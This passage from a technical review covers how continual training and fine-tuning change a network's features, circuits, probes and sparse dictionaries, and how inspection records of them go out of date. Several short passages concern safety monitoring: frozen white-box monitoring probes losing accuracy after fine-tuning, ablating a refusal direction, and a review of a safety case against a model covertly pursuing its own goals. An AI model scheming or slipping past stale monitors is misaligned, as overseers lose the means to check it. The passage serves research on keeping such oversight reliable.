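A skill can also suffer when its features keep their capacity. If a feature vector rotates or changes length while the weights that read it stay the same, those weights pick up the wrong amount of the feature. Masip and colleagues call this readout misalignment. Adjusting the weights can repair this kind of loss, but later layers cannot recover lost capacity.

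Two more quantities link features to tasks. The feature contribution, β, is the average product of the correct label and the feature's activation:

β_i = average of y(x) f_i(x)

It measures how well the feature predicts the label in the data, whatever the network does with it. The probe-feature alignment, γ, measures how strongly the network's readout weights w use the feature:

γ_i = w · φ_i

Of these quantities, γ comes closest to measuring how much a skill relies on each feature. Suppose a cat detector has one feature for ears and one for sofas, and half of the pictures show a cat on a sofa. Both features are 1 on those pictures and 0 on the rest, and the labels are 1 and −1, so each feature has a β of 0.5. If an update changes the two values of γ from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0.8), the detector's output for every picture stays the same, and so does its accuracy. But the change in γ shows that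 the detector now relies mostly on sofas instead of ears.

### How a new task moves old features

Masip and colleagues work out how training on a new task B changes the features in a simplified model with one linear readout. On average, one step of gradient descent moves feature i by

Δφ_i = −η ( Σ_j γ_j Σ_ij − β_i ) w

where η is the step size, Σ_ij is the average product of the activations of features i and j, and all the quantities belong to task B. The term in brackets equals the average of the prediction error multiplied by f_i. A feature therefore moves only if it is active on the new task and its activity is correlated with the errors there, and it moves along the new readout w.

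The formula also gives the effect of such a step on an old task A. If A's readout w_A stays fixed, its alignment with the feature changes by the same factor times w_A · w, which is zero when the two readouts are at right angles. Each additional readout removes some of the directions in which an old feature could move without harm.

In the best case, the two tasks use entirely different features. The old features are then inactive during training on the new task and don't change, unless the optimiser uses weight decay, which shrinks all weights. In theory, the worst case is when both tasks activate the same features but the features predict opposite labels.

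Experiments with the simplified model largely agreed, although the most damaging case was slightly different. Masip and colleagues packed 80 features into 20 dimensions, trained the model on five tasks in a row, and measured forgetting as the share of old performance lost. When tasks shared all their features, forgetting was 0.33 if the features had opposite roles and 0.36 if their old role was irrelevant to the new task. In the second case, the features are still active, but training does not preserve them because the new task does not use them.

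When the shared features had identical roles, forgetting was still 0.21, but refitting the readout removed almost all of it. New training had strengthened the features, so the old readout, which suited weaker ones, gave the wrong outputs. CKA stayed high, as it should, because the features' directions had hardly changed. Adding layers made forgetting worse, even for tasks that shared no features.

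### One dictionary for several checkpoints

The simplified model starts with known features. In a real network, researchers have to find them, often with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. Checkpoints would be hard to compare if each had its own dictionary, because feature 12 in one dictionary may not correspond to feature 12 in the next.

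A crosscoder fits one dictionary to all the checkpoints together. It combines the activations that an input x produces at every checkpoint t into one shared list of features, then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations from that list:

f(x) = g( Σ_t W_enc⁽ᵗ⁾ a⁽ᵗ⁾(x) + b )

a⁽ᵗ⁾(x) ≈ W_dec⁽ᵗ⁾ f(x) + b⁽ᵗ⁾

The function g sets all but the strongest features to zero. At each checkpoint t, a feature's vector is its column in W_dec⁽ᵗ⁾. For example, if the column for feature 12 gets shorter from one checkpoint to the next, the feature has faded, and if the column rotates, the feature's direction has changed.

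This design makes features comparable across checkpoints, but a single feature can't switch from responding to ears to responding to upholstery, because the formula gives it the same value for a given input at every checkpoint. If a unit in the network made that switch, the crosscoder would probably show one feature fading and another growing.

### A Vision Transformer learns ten classes

Masip and colleagues applied the method to a small Vision Transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. The network learned CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each: dogs and trucks, cats and automobiles, horses and birds, frogs and deer, and aeroplanes and ships. Each task had its own output layer, and nothing protected the old tasks during later training. Masip and colleagues repeated the experiment with four random seeds and fitted a separate crosscoder to each of the four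 networks, with 192 features for the 128 dimensions of a layer. For each task, they followed the five features with the highest product of β and γ.

Accuracy on each task dropped as the network learned later ones. The overlap between features changed little, but their vectors grew longer while the network learned the relevant task and grew shorter afterwards. After the second task, however, the vectors grew longer, probably because telling cats from automobiles has a lot in common with telling dogs from trucks.

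The alignment γ also fell, which could have been because features faded or because they turned away from the old readout. To find out which, Masip and colleagues built a new readout for each old task from the current feature vectors, weighted by their original importance. If the features had only turned, the new readout would have restored accuracy. It restored accuracy for the first task but helped only marginally for the others, so they concluded that fading was the main cause of the loss.

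That conclusion is plausible, but fading alone doesn't fully explain a wrong answer. If every feature shrank by half, the scores for both classes would shrink together (apart from a constant), and the higher score would usually stay higher. So the features must have faded unevenly, or other activity must have outweighed them. The rebuilt readout also used only five features, and an old skill may depend on more. Training a new linear classifier on the final network's activations would show more directly whether the information was gone.

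When all ten classes shared one output layer, the vectors shrank less and overlap seemed to matter more than when the outputs were separate. With separate outputs, two earlier layers gained capacity as training went on, a result Masip and colleagues call tentative.

Many of the crosscoder features that mattered most for telling dogs from trucks seemed to respond to the background, such as asphalt or grass, which suggests that the first skill relied partly on it. An inspector would want to follow this kind of reliance through later training. But accuracy fell on every old task, so the study shows forgetting rather than silent change, though its method is promising. Running the same analysis on a network trained with replay, like Si and Qin's, would show whether γ moves from one feature to another while accuracy holds.

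### Weaknesses of crosscoders

A crosscoder could also miss the change that γ would reveal. If ears and sofas always appear together in its training data, a sparse dictionary can represent both with one feature instead of two. The merged feature's vector is the sum of the two original ones, and its alignment with the readout is 1 both when the skill uses only ears and when it uses mostly sofas. To prevent this, the training data need pictures that separate the two cues, as a decorrelated test does. Masip and colleagues trained their crosscoders on pictures from all five tasks, which helps only if some later task separates the cues.

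The training penalty can also create false differences between checkpoints. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways that a crosscoder comparing a base language model with its chat version can make a shared feature look as if it belongs to only one of them. In "complete shrinkage", the penalty reduces the feature's vector for one model to zero, even though that model's activations still contain the feature. In "latent decoupling", both models contain the feature, but the crosscoder uses other dictionary entries to rebuild it in one of them.

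The first error matters for the Vision Transformer result because an artificially short vector looks like fading. Masip and colleagues limited each activation to six features, but they also trained with a small penalty on vector length. Accuracy did fall, so the effect is probably not entirely an artefact, but repeating the analysis without the penalty would show how much of the measured fading remains. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts* suggests BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest features across a batch of inputs and doesn't penalise length. This reduces both errors but may not remove them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses BatchTopK for the same reason.

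Masip and colleagues also warn that a dictionary can split one feature into several, and that refitting it with another random seed can produce different features. Their four seeds don't isolate this second problem, since each seed changed both the network and the crosscoder. Fitting several crosscoders with different seeds to the same five checkpoints would isolate it.

This instability also affects inspection records kept with a crosscoder. The dictionary covers only the checkpoints that existed when it was fitted. Refitting it after a sixth task may change or renumber the features, so a label for "feature 12" could become out of date even if the network has barely changed. Keeping the old dictionary and fitting only new vectors for the sixth checkpoint would preserve the numbering, but it might miss features that first appear with the new task.

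## Language models: do the circuits behind an old skill persist?

A language model learns most of its skills together, from a huge body of text, and developers often keep training it afterwards. Its shared components are attention heads and the feed-forward units that process the information at each word. Merullo and colleagues found that quite different skills can use many of the same heads. The model doesn't store a list of the parts each skill uses, so researchers have to find them by experiment. The subset they find is called a circuit, and it records which parts the skill used when they examined the model.

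### How researchers find a circuit

A standard test prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The experimenter also runs a corrupted prompt in which Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". To test how much one part of the model matters, the experimenter copies its activations from the corrupted run into the original run and measures the change in the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The parts with the largest effects make up the circuit.

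To check the circuit, the experimenter disables everything outside it by replacing those activations with corrupted or average ones. Faithfulness is the share of the whole model's performance that the circuit still achieves.

In this task, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer name-mover heads away from "John", and the name movers copy "Mary" to the output. A record of the circuit can name particular heads, such as head 6 in layer 4, or describe the algorithm the heads carry out.

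### Heads that change jobs during pre-training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the pre-training of Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each of four tasks, they looked at every saved checkpoint for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the full model's performance. Once a model had learned a task, its performance on that task mostly held or improved.

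The heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Another head, which helped the model continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", lost that role late in training, just as a head in layer 11 took on more of it.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues identified the relevant heads again at each checkpoint. For each step of the name task, they divided the effect of disabling the expected kind of head by the effect of disabling every part that could influence that step. The resulting shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the shares stayed stable even when individual heads changed roles.

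This is good evidence that a description of the algorithm can stay accurate after a list of the heads involved has become outdated, but only for one simple task, tested on 70 prompts. With a share of 50%, whatever produces the other half could also have changed. The head that stopped performing its function was in one of the smallest models, and circuits in larger models tended to keep more of the same components.

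However, larger models also replace important heads. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks how models make verbs agree with their subjects. In Pythia-1b, two heads in layer 15 handled almost all of this agreement early on, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. None of the models examined had the same three leading heads at steps 2,000 and 143,000, and the leaders often changed after the behaviour had stabilised. In these cases, a record of the most important head went out of date while the skill held steady. For Pythia-1b, a record made at step 18,000, an eighth of the way through training, would still have been correct at the end.

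*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares early and final circuits for induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The overlap, measured as the number of attention heads in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, was 0.33 for both Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and 0.29 for OLMoE.

The two scores of 0.33 mean different things for old records. In Pythia, some of the original heads dropped out, so claims that those heads support induction became false. In OLMo, heads joined but none left, so the early circuit made up a third of the final one. The heads listed in the old record still belonged to the circuit, but the list was no longer complete. The early circuits come from the first checkpoint at which any head qualified, when the skill was probably still developing, so this comparison is weaker evidence of silent change than the one for verb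 agreement.

### One job, two heads

Suppose that two heads, P and Q, can both copy "Mary" to the output, and that later training moves most of the job from P to Q:

| | P adds | Q adds | Mary's lead over John | Lead without P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| After | 0.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

The model's answer and its preference for that answer are unchanged. The record that P does most of the copying is now out of date, as is the ablation result that supported it, but the model still finds the name that occurs only once and copies it. If the combined output of P and Q is the same for every possible input, the handover changes only how the computation is described.

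Now suppose Q copies whichever name came second in the sentence. If Mary always comes second in the test prompts, the table would be the same even though the model relies on a different cue. With the names reversed, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Q would copy "John", the wrong name. The record "a head copies the correct name" would still seem to hold, because it is too vague to rule out this change. An algorithm-level record therefore has to include the cue that determines which name Q copies, and someone has to test that cue separately.

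Ablation can also make it look as if one head has taken over another's job when it hasn't. GPT-2 small has backup heads that start copying names when an experimenter disables the usual name movers. Suppose P still adds 3.0, but Q has learned to add an extra 2.5 whenever P is missing. Removing P then lowers the lead only from 3.5 to 3.0, although P is doing the same job as before. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) found that this kind of compensation for one GPT-2 name mover grew during fine-tuning, at least at first. Measuring what a head adds directly to the output, as well as what happens without it, helps to distinguish compensation from a real takeover.

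### A circuit that survived fine-tuning

The best evidence that records can last comes from Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes and asked what was in one of them. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions, replacing each remaining head's output with its average.

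| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, original 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0.01 at most. Vicuna is the most useful comparison because its accuracy hardly changed. With 500 test prompts, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the differences between 0.65, 0.66 and 0.67 are within noise.

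Prakash and colleagues also tested what information the heads carried. They took activations from a prompt whose answer was, for example, the third object listed and inserted them into a prompt whose answer was the first. If the heads carried the position of the answer, the model would name the third object in the second prompt. Many of the heads in the middle of the circuit had this effect, and it was about as strong in Vicuna as in Llama. The heads that fetched the object also kept their role and performed it somewhat better. So in this case, the skill's accuracy, the main parts of its circuit and the cue it relied on all survived an ordinary update. Few of the studies covered so far tested what a skill relied on both before and after an update.

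When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits afresh in Goat and FLoat, they found 175 heads, roughly including the original 72. The original heads could still do most of the task, but the claim that they were all the heads that mattered may not have lasted. The new search covered only the two models whose accuracy had risen, so it doesn't show whether extra heads had also joined in Vicuna.

### When the heads' roles change

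Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 small further on the name task, and its average lead for the correct name rose from about 3.5 to 11.6 after three epochs. Head 10 in layer 10, previously a backup, became a regular name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. An old note calling it a backup would now be wrong, although the algorithm was the same. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that GPT-2 already got about 98% of such prompts right, so accuracy would barely show this change.

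After three epochs, newly recruited heads contributed 2.2 of the new circuit's 11.5 points, so the original heads still accounted for about 80%. After 100 epochs, newly recruited heads contributed only 0.4 of 26.7 points. The original list of heads had become less complete and then more complete again, because those heads had grown much stronger.

A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText would be a better test of silent change, since its average lead was 3.46, almost the same as before fine-tuning. A newly discovered circuit reproduced the whole lead. But the comparison includes only the new circuit's size and performance, and we would need to know how many of the old heads it contained to judge whether the old record still holds.

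Chhabra and colleagues also tried to damage the skill by training on sentences that ended in a random name. After three epochs, the name movers could no longer copy the correct name, but the model still ranked "Mary" first on the example prompt, with a score of 21.70 to 21.40 for "Elizabeth". A test that only counts correct answers would have marked this one as correct. The example shows that a model can still give a correct answer after the recorded mechanism has largely failed, though one prompt doesn't show that accuracy held across the task, and ordinary fine-tuning isn't meant to break a skill. The small gap between "Mary" and the other names would have been a warning. Further training on correct sentences restored the original mechanism.

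Raw overlap figures can make circuits look more stable than they are. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and compared the circuits for answering them before and after. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains on correct answers, the new circuit contained about 52% of the original heads. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct attempts, it contained about 68%. But the circuit found after supervised fine-tuning used 46% of all the model's heads, so a random selection of that size would also contain about 46% of the originals. After reinforcement learning, the overlap expected by chance is 51%.

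The 52% overlap therefore suggests either that the circuit was extensively reorganised or that the search finds different heads each time. The second possibility should be taken seriously because the reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so some heads that had apparently left the circuit must have returned. Running the search twice on the unchanged model would show how much of the difference is noise. Either way, these circuits are for the skill that the training aimed to improve, so they provide little evidence about skills it didn't target.

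A list of attention heads can also omit changes in the connections between them. Wang and colleagues found that when models were fine-tuned on arithmetic, the connections in their circuits changed two to three times as much as the components. The models were poor at these tasks before fine-tuning, so the circuit behind an established skill might well be more stable.

### Probes and steering directions on later checkpoints

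A probe or steering vector specifies a direction in the model's activations, not the heads that write to it. It can therefore stay accurate when a different head starts performing a function, as long as the new head writes its result in the same direction.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B with its Instruct version and finds that the base model's direction for truthfulness still works well in the Instruct model. The direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Used as a probe on the Instruct model, the base model's direction was between 2.3 percentage points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than the Instruct model's own. The researchers also added or subtracted each direction to push the Instruct model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE". On a scale where 1 is a complete reversal,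 the two directions' effects differed by at most 0.04. This is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy because it shows that the base model's direction still affects the answers.

The locations of factual knowledge also seemed to persist. Du and colleagues inserted activations from a true statement and mapped which layers and word positions could turn a "FALSE" answer into "TRUE". The maps for the base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 or higher. But most of the influence was at the subject, the object and the last word, and any model reading these prompts might show the same pattern. A comparison with an unrelated model would show how much of the similarity comes from the task. Inserting the base model's activations into the post-trained model almost always worked, while the reverse often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training kept the old representations and added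 new ones.

Removing the base model's refusal direction from the Instruct model, by contrast, had almost no effect. The Instruct model still refused 95% of harmful requests, compared with 1% when its own direction was removed. But the base model refused only 21% of these requests, and removing the direction lowered that only to 17%, so the direction was a poor account of refusal even there. The result is therefore not a clear example of an old record becoming outdated.

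Results for frozen probes are more worrying. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), small amounts of fine-tuning on refusals lowered the AUC of probes by about 8 to 10 points on Qwen2.5-3B. On Qwen2.5-7B, one update with only 256 examples lowered it by 8.1 points. The probes were trained on XSTest, the same prompt set on which Duan found that old probes mostly kept working. What a probe detects therefore can't fully explain how long it keeps working, and the details of the update probably matter too.

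Duan repaired stale probes without new labels. The method runs the old and new models on the same prompts and uses the resulting pairs of activations to fit a map A that converts new activations into old ones. The old probe h is then applied to the converted activation, giving h(Aφ(x)), where φ(x) is the new model's activation for input x. This repaired all 111 stale cases in one set of tests. The standard for success was lenient (recovering half the lost AUC or reaching 0.70), but the AUC of probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. In these cases, the new model still contained most of the information but represented it differently. The benchmark scored the probes and not the models' own performance, so it can't establish that the models' skills held steady.

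Sometimes the information itself becomes harder to decode. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding. The score of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of one refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss.

Other probes last through far more training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) fitted a probe to Apertus-8B at step 400,000 to predict how well the model would do on benchmark questions. At step 2,627,000, the probe's AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.79 for a probe fitted at that step. The older probe held up well, but predicting success doesn't require information about how the model achieves it.

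### Feature dictionaries

A similar question is whether the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn still fit a model after it is updated. Du and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Kissane and others that dictionaries fitted to a base model can rebuild the activations of its chat version. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) measures the effect of pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. Before pruning, the original dictionary for Gemma 3 1B failed to explain 1.1% of the variation in the activations. This rose to 2.4% after a method called Wanda removed half the weights. With a cruder method that removes the smallest weights, it rose to 7.7%, and the average number of active features fell from 11.4 to 4.5. Pruning doesn't teach the model anything new, so further training could affect a dictionary differently.

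A dictionary can also rebuild activations accurately after a claim about one of its features has become false. Suppose feature 12 represents the name that occurs once, and the name-mover heads read it to find "Mary". If an update makes those heads read another feature instead, feature 12 may still be active on the same names, and the dictionary may rebuild activations as well as before. But it would no longer be true that feature 12 supplies the answer. To detect this, an experimenter would need to remove feature 12 at both checkpoints and compare how much Mary's lead falls. Crosscoders make it easier to match features between checkpoints, but this test is still necessary.

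## Which inspection records go out of date, and which checks show it

Whether an update makes an old record stale depends first on what the update moved. The table puts the main cases side by side.

| Case | What moves | What stays fixed | Did old accuracy hold? | Reliance measured before and after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLA | Components, and so effective models | Codes, until a task returns | Yes on average, with small gains | No |
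| Mendez and Eaton's modular networks | Layers, and so effective models | Compositions | Nearly, on digits and clothing | No, only in finished networks |
| APD with retroactive updates | Shared weights, masks and corrections | Each skill's total weights, almost exactly | Final averages within about a point of those without the updates | No |
| Share (Kaushik and colleagues) | Basis vectors and all coefficients, sometimes effective models | Pretrained weights | Yes on most of the six language tasks | No |
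| C3L (Elisha and colleagues) | The whole network | Concept masks | Roughly, with about three points lost on average | Yes, by saliency map |
| Greyscale pictures (Lee and colleagues) | The whole network | Nothing | Roughly equal across training histories | Across networks, not dates |
| ICICLE | Backbone and prototypes | Each prototype's class | No, it fell by 3 to 29 points | Partly, by highlighted region |
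| CI-CBM | Concept units and final layer | Backbone | No, not for old classes | No, only unit names at the end |
| Si and Qin's recurrent network | All weights | Nothing | Yes, almost always at least 0.95 | No, only internal activity |
| Vision Transformer (Masip and colleagues) | All shared layers | Old output layers | No | Partly, through γ |
| Pythia in pre-training | All weights, and the jobs of some heads | Nothing by design, though the name-task algorithm lasted | Mostly, or it improved | Yes, by disabling heads |
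| Llama-7B fine-tuned into Vicuna | Weights | Nothing by design, though the circuit lasted | Yes | Yes, by swapping activations |

Only Vicuna has a plain yes in both of the last two columns, and in that case the old inspection record was still accurate. In most of the other cases, researchers measured accuracy repeatedly but looked inside the model at most once.

### When each kind of record becomes false

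A component's name becomes false when the component starts responding to something else, as many of CI-CBM's concept units apparently did without their regulariser. It also becomes false when the learner replaces the component with a mixture of old ones, which a Share merge can do without changing any skill. The name stays correct after components are reordered, provided someone renumbers the record, and after most updates that change only compositions. Such an update can still make the name false if a new skill uses the component in an unfamiliar place, because the name has to apply there too.

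A list of coefficients keeps its full meaning only if the components it refers to stay frozen. APD and Share recompute the coefficients, so an old list no longer describes what the model uses, even if the skill is the same. In ELLA and the modular networks, the coefficients stay exactly the same, but the components they refer to change. A program that compares old lists with current ones would therefore flag skills in Share after a harmless merge but miss a harmful update in ELLA.

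An attribution to inputs, such as "this score depends on the beak", becomes false when the effective model starts using other inputs. It stays true under any re-description, because the function is still the same. The saliency map behind it may change, however, because methods such as LRP can produce different maps for two networks that compute the same function.

Ablation results for components go out of date more easily. This can happen when the skill changes, when the learner re-describes it, or when another component takes over part of the job. The results stay valid after updates to components the skill doesn't use, unless the skill starts using them.

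A fitted probe fails when the activity it reads rotates away from the probe's direction, even if the later weights rotate with it and every answer stays the same. The probe still works if later layers change, or if one head takes over from another without changing the direction. The alignment γ that Masip and colleagues use is more robust because its value stays the same when the readout and the feature vector rotate together, but the feature has to be located again before γ can be measured.

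A probe can also keep working after a skill stops relying on the feature the probe detects. If a network passes both features of the two-feature ELLA example to its last layer, a probe for x1 works equally well whether the skill uses x1 or x2.

### Is a changed file enough of a warning?

Comparing the old and new weight files reveals these changes. An unchanged file is excellent evidence that a record still holds, because the same weights, code and composition give the same skill, but a changed file shows only that the record might be out of date. In the ELLA example with 27 features, most of the directions that didn't affect the old outputs also left the old skill's weights exactly as they were. Vicuna's circuit also kept working even though its weights changed.

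Treating every changed file as a failed record would also create a lot of work, because a single shared component can appear in the records of dozens of skills. People would soon start ignoring the alarms.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on what conclusions test results can support, argues that after an update, the parts of an evaluation whose object, conditions or assumptions have changed must be reassessed, while evidence about the unchanged parts can often still be used. If models change too fast for evaluators to keep up, a proposed use may be impractical, but the speed of change is no reason to apply evidence about an earlier model to the current one.

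### Does a re-description harm anyone?

A re-description is harmless to someone who only uses the skill's answers, since those stay the same, but it matters to anyone who edits, disables or audits a model by component number.

In the ELLA skill whose two components rotated by 45°, switching off component 1 now leaves weights of (0.5, −0.5) instead of removing the skill entirely. If the ordinary inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the output on both is 0, so the skill looks disabled. On (1, −1), however, the output is 1, the same as before component 1 was switched off. Someone who disabled an unwanted skill this way and checked the result on the old test set would wrongly conclude that it was gone.

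An audit can fail for the same reason. Suppose an auditor approves every skill that doesn't use component 5, because that component once carried information about patients' ethnicity. After a merge, that information may be spread over components 2, 3 and 7. The rule would then approve skills that use the information, as long as they don't use component 5.

### Five checks

The most direct check compares an old skill's effective model before and after the update. For ELLA, this means subtracting the saved product L s from the current one. For APD, it means comparing total weights, and for a LoRA adapter, comparing the product BA rather than its two factors. The check requires one saved vector or matrix per skill and no test data. It doesn't show whether a difference matters, and it can't detect an out-of-date component name if the skill itself hasn't changed. It also works poorly in deep networks,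 where reordering the hidden units changes the weights without changing the function.

For a deep network, the alternative is to run the old composition on saved old components, run the current skill on the same inputs, and count how often they disagree. Each saved version of a model with seven billion parameters takes 14 GB if the whole model is copied at two bytes per weight, but a learner that changes only a small shared basis needs far less storage. The check needs two runs per input but no labels. It can miss changes if the inputs are poorly chosen, because two skills can agree on every old picture and differ on other inputs.

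Running the saved old code on the new components, and the new code on the saved old components, helps to find the cause of a difference. In the rotated example, the first pairing gives weights of (0.71, 0.71) and the second gives (0.71, −0.71). Both are wrong, but each code gives the correct weights, (1, 0), on its own components. When the matching pairs give the same weights and the crossed pairs don't, the update has changed the skill's code but not its weights.

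Before comparing coefficients, an inspector should match the components across versions. For vectors, it is enough to scale each one to length 1 and make the table of dot products described for Share, whose entries are then cosines. If each old component has one near-perfect match, the inspector can correct the numbering, signs and scales, and then compare the coefficients. Otherwise, comparing them is meaningless. A program that always picks the best match will return one even when none is good, so the inspector should set a minimum score. Whole layers are harder to match because the inspector has to compare their activity on chosen inputs, which brings back the problem of two cues that always occur together.

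Repeating an old ablation takes one round of testing for each component. The inspector has to use the same inputs and replacement value as before. If the procedure has any randomness, the inspector should first run the ablation twice on an unchanged model. The results can still be misleading if backup components compensate for the missing part.

A decorrelated test takes the most human work, since someone has to think of a cue and make or find inputs that separate it from the others. Edited pictures may also look odd enough to change the answer for unrelated reasons. The test can't detect re-descriptions, and it covers only the cues someone thought of.

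The other checks can reduce this guesswork. For a linear skill, the difference between the old and new weights shows which inputs the two versions disagree on most. In the cue-switching example the difference is (−0.8, 0.8), so the inputs to try are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For a deep network, an inspector can run the old and current skills on a large pool of unlabelled pictures and look at the ones where they disagree.

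The next table applies the checks to both ELLA examples, which use the same old inputs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). In the first example, the skill's weights change from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0.8), so it goes from relying only on the first input coordinate to relying mostly on the second. In the second example, the components rotate but the skill stays the same, so only the component records are out of date.

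| Check | Switch of cues | Rotation of components |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the effective models | Caught, with a difference of (−0.8, 0.8) | No difference, so the skill is intact |
| Run both versions on old inputs | Missed, because the outputs agree | Outputs agree |
| Match the components | Caught, with a cosine of 0.24 | Caught, because every cosine is 0.71 or −0.71 |
| Remove a component, old inputs | Missed | Missed |
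| Remove a component, conflicting inputs | Caught, because the output before removal has changed | Caught, because components 1 and 2 swap roles |
| Set x2 to zero, old inputs | Caught, because the output now falls by 0.8 | Output doesn't fall either time |
| Decorrelated test | Caught, with accuracy falling from 100% to 0% | 100% both times |

An inspector who repeats a component ablation only on ordinary data can confirm a record that is false. In the rotated example, removing component 1 takes the output on (1, 1) from 1 to 0, and removing component 2 leaves it at 1. Both results are the same before and after the rotation. On (1, −1), however, the rotation reverses the roles, so removing component 2 now takes the output to 0 and removing component 1 leaves it unchanged.

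No single check is enough, but it is reasonable to start with those that take the least work. Matching components and subtracting effective models take little enough work to do after every update. If the effective model hasn't changed, only the component-level records need attention. If it has changed, or if nobody can write one down for the skill, the inspector should run the saved version beside the current one and reserve the decorrelated test for the skills that matter most.

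### What a record must contain

None of these checks is possible if the original record is just a sentence such as "the skill relies on x1". To be checkable later, a record needs at least five things. This is what they would look like for the old skill in the cue-switching example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component version | Basis saved after task 1, with code 1 and effective weights (1, 0) |
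| Inputs | All four combinations of 1 and −1, kept out of replay |
| Method | Set one feature at a time to 0 and measure the change in output |
| Result | Without x1 the output is 0, and without x2 it doesn't change |
| Void if | Either effective weight is more than 0.05 from its saved value |

The limit of 0.05 is only an example, but the condition should be one that a program can test without human interpretation. For a deep network, the condition might be that the saved and current skills disagree on more than 2% of a set of decorrelated pictures. A record about a component needs a separate condition, such as a cosine below 0.95 with the saved component. After the rotation, the record about x1 would then correctly remain valid, and the component's name would correctly be void.

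Safety engineers have been developing similar record-keeping for safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a process that reopens the affected claims after a change and raises a claim's version number once someone has regenerated its evidence. Each claim includes an estimated cost for new evidence, which engineers can weigh against the danger when deciding what to redo first. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) requires evidence about changing systems to have timestamps and an automatic trail back to earlier versions.

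Conditions that void the evidence are easy to leave out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. The reviewers want the case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it, especially because developers are deliberately building many of the abilities that could undermine it. A condition based on ordinary behaviour would be too weak for an inspection record, because a silent change doesn't show up in ordinary behaviour.

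*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes the most detailed scheme, an "Evidence Validity Register". Each entry records the exact configuration tested (the model, prompts, tools, data and so on), the test conditions, date, owner, uncertainty and review date. It also lists the components that the evidence depends on and how critical each one is. If the evidence depends critically on a component, a major change to that component invalidates the evidence, a minor change requires a new test, and a patch requires a person to confirm that the evidence still holds. If the component is only "relevant", a patch has no effect. Evidence with no declared dependencies needs a new test after any change larger than a patch.

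Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested the register, and the worked example, a customer-service agent that issues refunds, is invented. For shared components, the weak point is that someone has to decide how large a change is. A developer who judges by test scores would call the switch of cues a patch, so a record that listed the component as relevant would stay in force. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns of the same mistake with robots, where learning during use can improve performance while weakening limits that engineers had validated, so a better average score isn't a sufficient reason to deploy an update. Developers should judge the size of a change by one of the checks above instead of by test scores.

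The register also doesn't account for many small changes adding up, and Srivastava leaves organisations to set their own limit. This is a serious gap for continual learners, because each update may be tiny while the total movement is unbounded, as in ELLA. Organisations can avoid the problem by comparing the current skill with the version named in the record rather than the version before the latest update.

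### The EU AI Act and systems that keep learning

The same question arises under the European Union's AI Act, which places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, such as tools that rank job applicants. These systems must go through a conformity assessment, which checks them against the requirements. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, explains what happens when such a system changes later.

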